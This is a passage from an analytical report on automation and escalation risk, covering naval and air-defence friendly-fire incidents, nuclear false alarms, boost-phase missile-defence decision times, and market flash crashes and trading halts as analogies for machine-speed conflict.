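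That restraint depends on nobody being aboard. A destroyer captain who sees 30 small boats approaching has a crew to protect and may not know whether the boats are armed. Uncrewed vessels could therefore cause more incidents. Most would end harmlessly, but in a few a crew would have very little time to decide. Uncrewed vessels remove the physical limits on how fast a clash can escalate only where armed boats are already close by. Naval agreements could limit how close these vessels come, but the United States is preparing to use more of them. Keating reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026 to oversee drones and AI.

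### Near misses and the public record

The incident involving the Chinese ship became public months later, because people familiar with it talked to reporters. Nobody could have hidden the deaths in Minab, but the findings about their cause stayed secret. Such records show that a failure is possible, and often how it happened, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common such failures are.

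The near misses that leak to the press also tend to be those that someone caught at the last minute, because an error that an officer catches at a desk is not news. Other errors may never be recognised. If the Americans had boarded the ship and found ordinary goods, they might have assumed that the crew had already unloaded the nuclear components.

Even a complete list would have to be long to be reassuring. If the military knew of 20 false reports like this one, all of which had ended without fighting, the chance that the next one leads to fighting could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

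Civil aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, with some protection from punishment. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports cannot give exact rates either, but they can reveal problems before anyone dies. Armed forces also investigate their accidents, but they rarely publish what they learn about intelligence and targeting.

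According to IANS, Warner, Reed and Coons wanted inspectors general to examine Minab, the Chinese ship and any other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting that the government had not disclosed.

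## Incident records from air defence and nuclear warning

A warship may take days to reach a crisis, but once it is there, an approaching aircraft can force its captain to decide within minutes. The time available depends on the ship's radar, its weapons and the speed of whatever is coming:

*time to decide = (distance at detection − distance at which the ship must fire) ÷ closing speed*

On 3 July 1988, the captain of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* faced an aircraft that appeared on radar about 47 nautical miles away and approached at roughly 380 knots. If it flew straight at the ship and he had to fire before it came within 10 nautical miles, he had about six minutes. Turning round and fleeing at 30 knots would have added only about 30 seconds.

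### The *Vincennes* and Flight 655

The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes the shootdown almost second by second. Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible threat for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, thought the real decision took less than a minute, because the gunboats and a jammed gun had most of Rogers's attention. A human was in the loop throughout. Only Rogers or his tactical action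 officer could release a missile, and Rogers turned the firing key himself. He had held fire at 20 nautical miles, the distance at which he had earlier planned to shoot.

The ship's Aegis system, which combined a powerful radar with computers and missiles, correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but the crew believed they were watching an Iranian F-14 fighter dive towards them. One operator had selected the airliner on his screen, but the device that queries aircraft transponders stayed pointed at the airfield, where it probably picked up a military plane on the ground. In the last half minute, another sailor kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The officer who passed this on to Rogers didn't check his own console, which showed the right altitude. Rogers's large screens could not display altitude.

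Navy medical experts blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack distort what they see to fit it. Samuel Cox, the director of the Navy's history office, gives another explanation in *The Fog of War* (2018). He writes that Rogers used an old track number when he asked about the airliner, and that the computer had since given that number to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks in the data link between the ships. If Cox is right, poor design helped cause the false report of a dive, and panic played a smaller part.

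The reviewers also disagreed about whether better information would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer alone, and Crist thought the report of a dive may have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that better information would have helped. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and it was heading for them and not answering the radio.

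Commander David Carlson of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* saw that the aircraft was climbing and gave off no fighter radar signals, and he correctly judged it to be an airliner. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the crew of the *Vincennes* had better information. Rogers had also reduced his own time to decide by chasing the gunboats into Iranian waters. With the aircraft flying at 380 knots, every extra 10 nautical miles of distance would have given him another minute and a half.

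Fogarty recommended showing altitude on the large screens, making the transponder device follow the selected aircraft, and training crews in scenarios that include airliners. He advised no change to the rules on when to fire.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The US Army's ground-based air defence system, Patriot, has semi-automatic and automatic modes, according to an Army psychologist who had worked on it since the 1970s (CNAS, 2017). The crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. Patriots shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, probably in a different mode each time.

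On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. FlightGlobal reported that the newly trained crew were cut off from other units because parts of their communications equipment were still on the way to the Gulf. They also could not read a basic identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. Energy Daily adds that the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were generic and did not reflect that Iraq was unlikely to be using them.

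After that, crews kept their launchers on standby. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. A battery's screen showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Commanders then barred crews from using the fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

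The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that the two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the war. This is consistent with the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, which found that Patriots also engaged all nine Iraqi missiles threatening the areas they defended. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the software had misidentified only one flight in 10,000, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones.

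Designers had built Patriot for heavy missile attacks, in which nearly everything on the screen would be hostile, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills crews needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied" after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, repairs to the faulty identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

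These cases make it hard to draw a single rule about trusting machines. Rogers might not have shot down the airliner if he had believed his computer, but the Tornado's crew died because soldiers did believe theirs. More operator control would have done little to protect the Tornado unless the battery also had a working link to someone who knew the jet was there.

### A fighter over the Red Sea

Better equipment has not ended such mistakes. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting, the *Harry S. Truman*. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been attacking the carrier's group. The group had already shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The cruiser's crew mistook jets returning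 to the carrier for more cruise missiles. They fired at two jets, hitting one and narrowly missing the other, and targeted a third friendly aircraft without firing, according to a Business Insider article reprinted by Ubirata Online. Both people in the downed jet ejected and survived.

The Navy published its findings a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page investigation that found rapid missteps that night, following a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. By the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late to send "Bittersweet", the code word for possible friendly fire. The Navy's summary, reprinted by SeaWaves, lists a lack of opportunities for integrated training among the causes. Officials called the shootdown preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of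 Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

The warning code works as a brake only if somebody notices in time. Joint training works earlier, because a crew that has practised with a carrier's pilots is more likely to recognise a normal landing approach and would need less of the few minutes available to do so.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Officers who watch for nuclear attack have a little more time than a ship's crew. They have at most about half an hour for an intercontinental missile, and perhaps 10 to 15 minutes for one fired from a submarine close to shore. Leaders who trust that some of their own weapons will survive can also wait until the missiles land before responding.

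| Date | Apparent threat | Cause | What ended the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet attack on the United States | Exercise data in a live warning computer | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty 46-cent computer chip | The numbers made no sense, and the sensors showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected from high clouds | The duty officer judged the alarm false, and ground radars saw nothing |
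| 25 January 1995 | A possible American missile off Norway | A scientific rocket | Russian leaders waited, and its course led away from Russia |
| 9 March 2022 | An Indian cruise missile entering Pakistan | An accidental launch | It carried no warhead and hurt nobody, and Pakistan held fire |

In both American cases, officers could check the computer's message against the sensors that were supposed to have produced it. They did so within minutes, but some forces had already reacted. In 1979, fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. In 1980, bomber crews started their engines. Such precautions can alarm the other side if it sees them, so even a false alarm that officers quickly dismiss can start a chain of reactions. The Americans later built a separate site for testing warning software and added error checks to the messages.

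Stanislav Petrov, who is often said to have saved the world, was the Soviet duty officer in 1983 when a satellite system reported one missile launch and then four more. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, badly worsening relations with Washington. Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors, though he later admitted that he had not been sure. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it had only recently entered service.

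His judgement mattered, because passing on the warning as genuine would have given Soviet leaders a frightening few minutes. But Petrov could not launch anything. His superiors would probably have looked for confirmation from ground radars, which worked independently of the satellites and would have shown no missiles some minutes later. Nobody knows what they would have done before then. Petrov was also partly lucky, since the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack with a few missiles.

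The 1995 rocket was launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about it weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Some specialists on Russia's forces doubt that the danger was as great as his statement suggests. Either way, Russian leaders were willing to wait a few more minutes, and further tracking showed that the rocket was not a threat.

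The missile India launched into Pakistan in 2022 was real, so a second sensor would not have helped. Pakistan's air force tracked it as it flew about 124 kilometres inside the country in less than four minutes. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later and eventually dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to fire back but held off because something seemed wrong with the attack. A single missile without a warhead would be an unusual start to a war, and Pakistan's leaders had time to notice this because nothing required them to respond at once. Waiting would have been much harder if the missile had hit a crowded building.

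### What the records leave out

Air defence records and nuclear warning records are biased in opposite directions. The shooting down of an airliner becomes public, but usually nobody outside the ship hears about it when a crew nearly shoots one down. The public knows about the third aircraft that the *Gettysburg* targeted only because investigators were examining the loss of another.

Every known nuclear warning alarm ended without a nuclear strike. The record could hardly include one that led to nuclear war, because historians would probably not be around to compile it. Some alarms also remain secret, especially in Russia and China, and governments have reasons to play down those they admit.

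A 1980 US Senate report gives a partial count. Over 18 months, it found 147 false alarms serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. None led to a launch, but even if every alarm carried the same risk, that record would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of an alarm leading to a launch was below about 2 per cent. At nearly 100 alarms a year, a 2 per cent chance would mean about two launches a year. The true risk was surely far lower, but the evidence for that comes from how the checks worked rather than from the count.

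First accounts can also mislead. Crowe initially told the public that Flight 655 had been diving and was outside its normal air corridor. Both statements were wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted after Fogarty's report came out. Investigators could correct them because Aegis had recorded its data on tape.

### Missile defence in the boost phase

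Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would leave even less time than the crew of the *Vincennes* had. The plan includes thousands of interceptors in orbit, which would hit enemy missiles in the boost phase, the three to five minutes while their rocket engines burn. During this phase, a missile is bright and easy to see, and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. The interceptor constellation does not exist yet (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

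The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates how much time defenders would have to intercept North Korean missiles. Clouds hide a rocket at first, and sensors then need time to work out its direction, so defenders cannot aim at a solid-fuelled missile until about 45 seconds after launch. To protect Boston from the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, an interceptor would have to hit it within about 145 seconds of launch. That leaves about 100 seconds for the interceptor's flight, minus any time a person takes to decide.

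With more interceptors, a defender can give people more time to decide whether to fire. According to the American Physical Society, stopping ten Hwasong-18s launched together would take about 16,000 interceptors if they fired almost automatically, and about 36,000 if people had 30 seconds to decide. The number rises because an interceptor with less time to fly cannot reach as far, and the area it covers shrinks with the square of its reach. If a 30-second delay shortens each interceptor's reach by a third, it covers four-ninths of the area, and the defender needs 2.25 times as many. For ten of the slower-burning, liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15s, the same delay raises the total only from about 4,000 to 5,500.

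Some plans assume even faster reactions. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) consider a system that releases an interceptor 15 seconds after launch, and they infer that a recent Congressional Budget Office estimate used a similar figure. They think this would need a breakthrough in sensors and would leave "functionally no decision time". The system could also attack peaceful space launches or sounding rockets. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was a sounding rocket, and it took minutes of tracking to establish that it was harmless.

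General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift towards automation as a threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who support the programme, report his remarks in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* and argue that a large attack would leave no time for a human decision on each shot. Requiring human approval in peacetime would also weaken the defence. On the American Physical Society's figures, a constellation of 16,000 interceptors designed to fire automatically could stop only about four of the ten Hwasong-18s if a person took 30 seconds to approve firing. An enemy planning a surprise attack would presumably strike while human approval was still required.

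Supporters can reasonably argue that automating a defensive shot is less dangerous than automating an attack. An interceptor aims at an object in the sky, and one that misses a false target may do no harm. If it works, leaders may not have to retaliate in a hurry. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defence gives senior decision-makers time and options in a crisis. Failing to fire can also be much deadlier than firing by mistake. Class slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare thousands of possible deaths from failing to fire with fewer than ten from hitting a friendly aircraft. If failing to fire at a real missile would kill 1,000 people and hitting a friendly aircraft would kill 10, firing minimises expected deaths whenever the chance that the target is a real missile exceeds about 1 per cent.

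That threshold depends heavily on what else might be in the sky. If the mistaken target were an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold would rise to about 22 per cent. The crews of the *Vincennes*, the Patriots and the *Gettysburg* all believed they were defending themselves, so a defensive purpose did not make their shots safe.

Boost-phase defence poses additional dangers because it intercepts rockets over or near the country that launched them. Destroying a Russian or Chinese satellite launcher by mistake would look much more like an attack than an act of defence. Even hitting an actual missile might leave its warhead intact, and the American Physical Society warns that a warhead from North Korea could then land in China, Russia or Canada.

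Leaders could make some of the decision beforehand, for example by authorising automatic fire for a few hours in a crisis, and only against launches from North Korea. This would need no extra interceptors and would keep the system from firing at a research rocket in Norway, but the system would still treat a North Korean satellite launch during those hours as an attack.

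## Market records of automated cascades

Armed forces have little data on what happens when automated systems react to each other, but financial markets have a great deal, because trading programs do this all day and exchanges record the time of every order.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) studies the best-known crash using regulators' data that show the accounts behind each trade, the order of trades within each second and which side acted first. The data show what each program did but not its code. The account data are also confidential, so other researchers will probably never be able to check the results.

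### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices had already been falling that day amid fears about Greek government debt. In the afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

The main account of what followed is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the CFTC, the futures regulator, wrote with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The times below are in New York time.

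| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's selling program starts |
| 2:45:28 | E-mini futures have fallen 5.1 per cent, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Futures trading resumes, and prices soon start to rise |
| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, about $40 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| 3:08 | Futures are back near their earlier level |

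Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of the trading came from fast programs trading contracts with one another. In 14 seconds just before the pause, the accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues classed as high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200.

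This trading made the fund's program sell faster. If volume doubles from 30,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, a 9 per cent rule raises sales from 2,700 a minute to 5,400, even if the extra volume is just the same contracts being traded repeatedly.

None of these programs had to malfunction for the crash to happen, which fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident. In the published version of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko and colleagues report that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days.

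Prices depended even more on buyers than on sellers. As prices fell, long-term sellers sold about 84,000 contracts more than they bought, while long-term buyers took only about 50,000. By 2:45:28, there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. Over the next 23 minutes, long-term sellers sold even more, about 110,000 contracts, but buyers now matched them and the price rose 6.4 per cent.

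The fund also sold faster after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and its program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Its later pace works out to about 7,300 contracts a minute, nearly three times the earlier one.

### The five-second pause

The exchange's software triggered the pause automatically. It does this when a chain of stop orders (standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a set level) would move the price too far. For five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. An auction then set a new starting price.

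The five-second pause was far too short for anyone to investigate the crash, but it let buy orders build up before the next sale. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of such pauses. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might not be enough after major news.

The pause may not fully explain the recovery. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, a separate study with the same title, found that reports of some trades had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labelling these trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Buyers may have stayed away because they didn't trust the prices on their screens. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and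 add that the pause may have been necessary for the data problem to clear. The pause and the labelling happened within moments of each other, so their effects cannot be separated using this crash alone.

The pause also applied only to the futures. Many individual shares, including Accenture's, kept falling after it, and more than 20,000 trades were executed at least 60 per cent away from 2:40 p.m. prices. Regulators later introduced trading halts for individual stocks.

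### The argument over the cause

The official report blames the crash on a large, hurried sale in an already nervous market. Nanex, a market data company, argued instead that delays in price feeds set it off, and that the fund's program had only offered contracts for others to buy. But the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available.

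Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation. Traders normally keep prices aligned by buying on one exchange and selling on another. Yueshen's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, says this activity broke down just before the crash, leaving sellers dependent on the buyers in a single market. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the breakdown cost the fund $99 million to $230 million. Yueshen still describes the true cause of the crash as unknown.

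In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, regulators alleged that he had "directly contributed" to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but his plea does not establish that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that he did, because orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices.

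Whatever the cause, the futures fell for 13 minutes, long enough for someone at the fund to stop its program. The fund's only previous sale of this size, done partly by hand, had taken five hours, according to Practical Stock Investing's *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"*. A price limit, or an instruction to check with a manager after the first 10,000 contracts, would have slowed this sale too.

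### Price spikes too brief for anyone to stop

Some price movements are too fast for people to react to. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues studied sudden jumps and falls in the prices of individual shares in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counted 18,520 such movements between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds.

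Neil Johnson and his colleagues argued that at timescales below roughly one second, markets enter an all-machine phase in which they behave differently. Many programs share a few strategies and sometimes all act at once. Johnson called this a "cyber mob" in a university press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), and suggested that the same mathematics might apply to cyber-warfare.

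Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, offer a simpler explanation. US rules protect only the best price on each exchange. A trader can use an "intermarket sweep order" to take the best-priced shares on every exchange, then keep trading at worse prices on a single exchange, even while others still have better ones. In October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in less than 400 milliseconds, and 57 of the 58 trades involved were marked as intermarket sweep orders.

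About 68 per cent of the 5,140 events that Golub and colleagues examined fit this pattern. The label doesn't identify the sender, so several programs reacting to each other could have left similar traces. Another 28 per cent fit neither of the patterns they defined, and some of those may have been chain reactions. But if a single large order can explain most of the spikes, the figure of 18,520 is weak evidence of how often machines trigger each other.

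More recent data are also evidence against chain reactions. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 ultrafast extreme events in 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines had 444 of the 2021 events in a single day, during a wave of speculative buying, but even without those the 2021 total is about twice that of 2014. Most of the events came soon after the main trading session opened or closed, when few orders tend to be waiting. A single jump in the quoted price often accounted for most of the movement, and a person's order could cause such a jump as easily as a program's.

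### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. The SEC found that a technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using years before. New orders reactivated this function, which kept buying and selling after customers' orders had been filled because engineers had since moved the code that counted completed trades.

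Knight had several chances to stop the losses. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that would stop trading.

Knight's staff tried to diagnose the problem while the system was still running. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it worked. This reactivated the old function on those servers too, so the faulty orders multiplied. Knight had no clear procedure for disconnecting the system before looking for the cause.

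Knight's staff noticed the problem but got stuck at "understanding", one of the five steps of intervention. They could have stopped it without understanding it by switching off the router. That would have interrupted customers' business, but Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so almost any interruption would have been cheaper.

### Citigroup's mistaken order

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell shares worth $58 million but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. According to British regulators, a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down.

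Other controls blocked $255 billion of the order automatically. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell it over the rest of the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion of shares when the trader cancelled the order. The sales coincided with a brief fall of as much as 8 per cent in Stockholm's main index.

The warnings failed, but the program sold slowly enough to give the trader time to notice, and more than 99 per cent of what had reached it was still unsold. A program selling at full speed would have done far more damage before anyone reacted, so the designers had built in something like physical friction, perhaps without meaning to. A hard limit on the size of the whole order would have been better, because it would not have depended on the trader's attention.

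### Whether AI traders will react alike

Suppose 100 trading programs each have a 1 per cent chance of selling in a given minute. If they decide independently, the chance that ten or more sell together is less than one in ten million. If all 100 run the same model on the same data, the chance that they all sell at once is 1 per cent. Something similar happened in August 2007, when several hedge funds with similar mathematical strategies suffered large losses over the same few days.

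The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could lead firms to hold similar investments and act alike under stress. Experimental evidence is mixed. In a paper published through the US Federal Reserve that year, economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models play a trading game that other researchers had given to finance professionals. The models copied other traders less than the professionals had and relied more on their own information, although instructions to maximise profit could lead them to copy others.

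That makes copying less of a worry, but programs can act alike without copying each other. Each player in the game got a private clue about an asset's value. In a real crash, thousands of programs would read the same headline at the same moment, and the game did not test whether they would interpret it the same way.

Instructions may affect how a language model trades as much as the choice of model does. In a simulated stock market built by the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025), language models followed whatever strategy he assigned, including buying cheap shares or chasing a rising price. Firms that use the same model could therefore trade in opposite directions, or crowd into the same trades if their instructions were similar.

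Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) studied simpler programs that learn by trial and error. Without communicating, the programs learned to trade less aggressively and made larger profits than they would have in open competition, partly because they all overreacted to early losses in the same way. Programs that learn the same way can make the same mistakes, though here the result was timid trading rather than a rush to sell. These three studies used artificial markets, so they can't show how often real AI traders would sell together.

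### How far the comparison with war goes

Altmann and Sauer treat the 2010 crash as a precedent for flash war, but navies have no exchange that can pause both sides. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme trades after the crash. This remedy is limited even in markets, since Knight's trades were cancelled in only six of the roughly 150 stocks affected.

Traders also have a built-in incentive to correct extreme prices. When a sound company's shares fall to one cent, anyone who buys them can expect a large profit, so restraint gets stronger as the price moves further from normal. This restraint acts like a large value of *a* or *b* in Richardson's equations. Damage to a fleet creates no such reward for de-escalation, and may tempt the enemy to destroy the rest of it.

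Weapons software would also have to cope with far more misleading data than trading software does. Navies routinely use decoys and false signals, whereas in markets Sarao was prosecuted for spoofing.

In one way, though, markets may make machine conflict look more likely than it is. More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini on the day of the crash, while a naval clash might involve a handful of commanders who can order their weapons to hold fire.

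Knight's failure applies to war more easily because it required neither a rival nor a cascade. A navy could lose control of its own drones in the same way if its officers looked for the fault before switching the drones off.

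## Evidence on trading halts

Stock exchanges have paused trading in real crises for decades, so trading halts are the most thoroughly tested circuit breakers. Exchange records show prices before and after each halt, but nobody can observe the same day without it. A halt usually comes at one of the most turbulent moments of the day, and trading would often be calmer half an hour later even without the halt. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore overstates the halt's calming effect.

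### How the American rules developed

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) quotes a presidential task force's conclusion that planned pauses were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". In 1988 US exchanges agreed to stop trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400.

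Those falls equalled 12 and 19 per cent at the time, but the same number of points became a smaller percentage as share prices rose. The exchanges raised the first trigger to 350 points, but that was still a fall of only 4.5 per cent when the Dow reached it on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for 30 minutes. The Dow hit the second trigger within 24 minutes of trading resuming, and the market closed for the day. SEC staff found little sign that buyers had been running out.

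The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10 per cent, slightly more than the market fell in the 2010 flash crash. The current US rules use the S&P 500 index and lower thresholds.

| Rule | Falls that pause trading | Fall that closes the market for the day |
|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | About 4.5% (30 minutes) | About 7.2%, because it came in the last hour |
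| United States, current | 7% and 13% (15 minutes each) | 20% |
| China, January 2016 | 5% (15 minutes) | 7% |
| South Korea, 2026 | 8% and 15% (20 minutes each) | 20% |

Individual securities have their own circuit breakers. *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis* (Moise, 2023) describes the first version, which halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. Price bands later replaced it. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, the bands block any trade too far from the security's average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100 and the band is 5 per cent, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

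### Four halts in ten days

The US market-wide rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date | Time the S&P 500 was down 7% | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

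The index fell further after every halt. The halts were meant to keep trading orderly, not to stop prices from falling, since the pandemic was a good reason for shares to be worth less. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group judged that they succeeded. Prices moved less from second to second once trading had resumed, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt.

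The group consisted of exchanges, the brokers' regulator FINRA and advisers from financial firms, so it was partly assessing its members' own system. Its report is also inconsistent about how far volatility fell. In the detailed analysis, volatility settled near the level of other turbulent days that spring, but in the conclusions it returned to its calm January level. The first account is more believable because the news was still terrible.

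A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's trade body, also found that selling pressure eased after the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports mixed results. Just after reopening, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, but people traded more, and in particular they bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) found lower volatility but wider gaps between buying and selling prices after halts on European trading venues.

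This evidence does not prove that the market needed to stop. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold and thought trading would probably have been fine without the halts. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening bell, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. The US central bank and government also announced emergency measures that month, which makes it even harder to tell what calmed investors.

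The halts worked mechanically, with one small gap. Automatic messages stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, but the futures exchange CME did not receive the data feed that carried them. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand, about a minute late each time. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays.

### China's four-day experiment

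China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a sharp fall in share prices the previous year. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the main index fell 5 per cent and trading paused for 15 minutes. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7 per cent and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the whole session, including the pause, lasted 30 minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that day.

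*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. Many people suspected a magnet effect, in which traders sell early because a halt is near and so make the halt more likely. For example, an investor who expects trading to halt after a 7 per cent fall has a strong reason to sell when the fall reaches 6 per cent.

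Chen and his co-authors worked out how this could happen even if nobody panics. Their model has two investors who trade one share. The market closes when the price falls below *(1 − α)S₀*, where *S₀* is the opening price and *α* is the permitted fall, and in the basic version it stays closed for the rest of the day. The more optimistic investor borrows to buy extra stock. While the market is open, he can sell a little after each fall to keep his debt under control. Once it closes he cannot sell, and further bad news could ruin him, so he sells stock to repay his loan before the market closes. The pessimist is then the only buyer, and he will pay only what he thinks the stock is worth.

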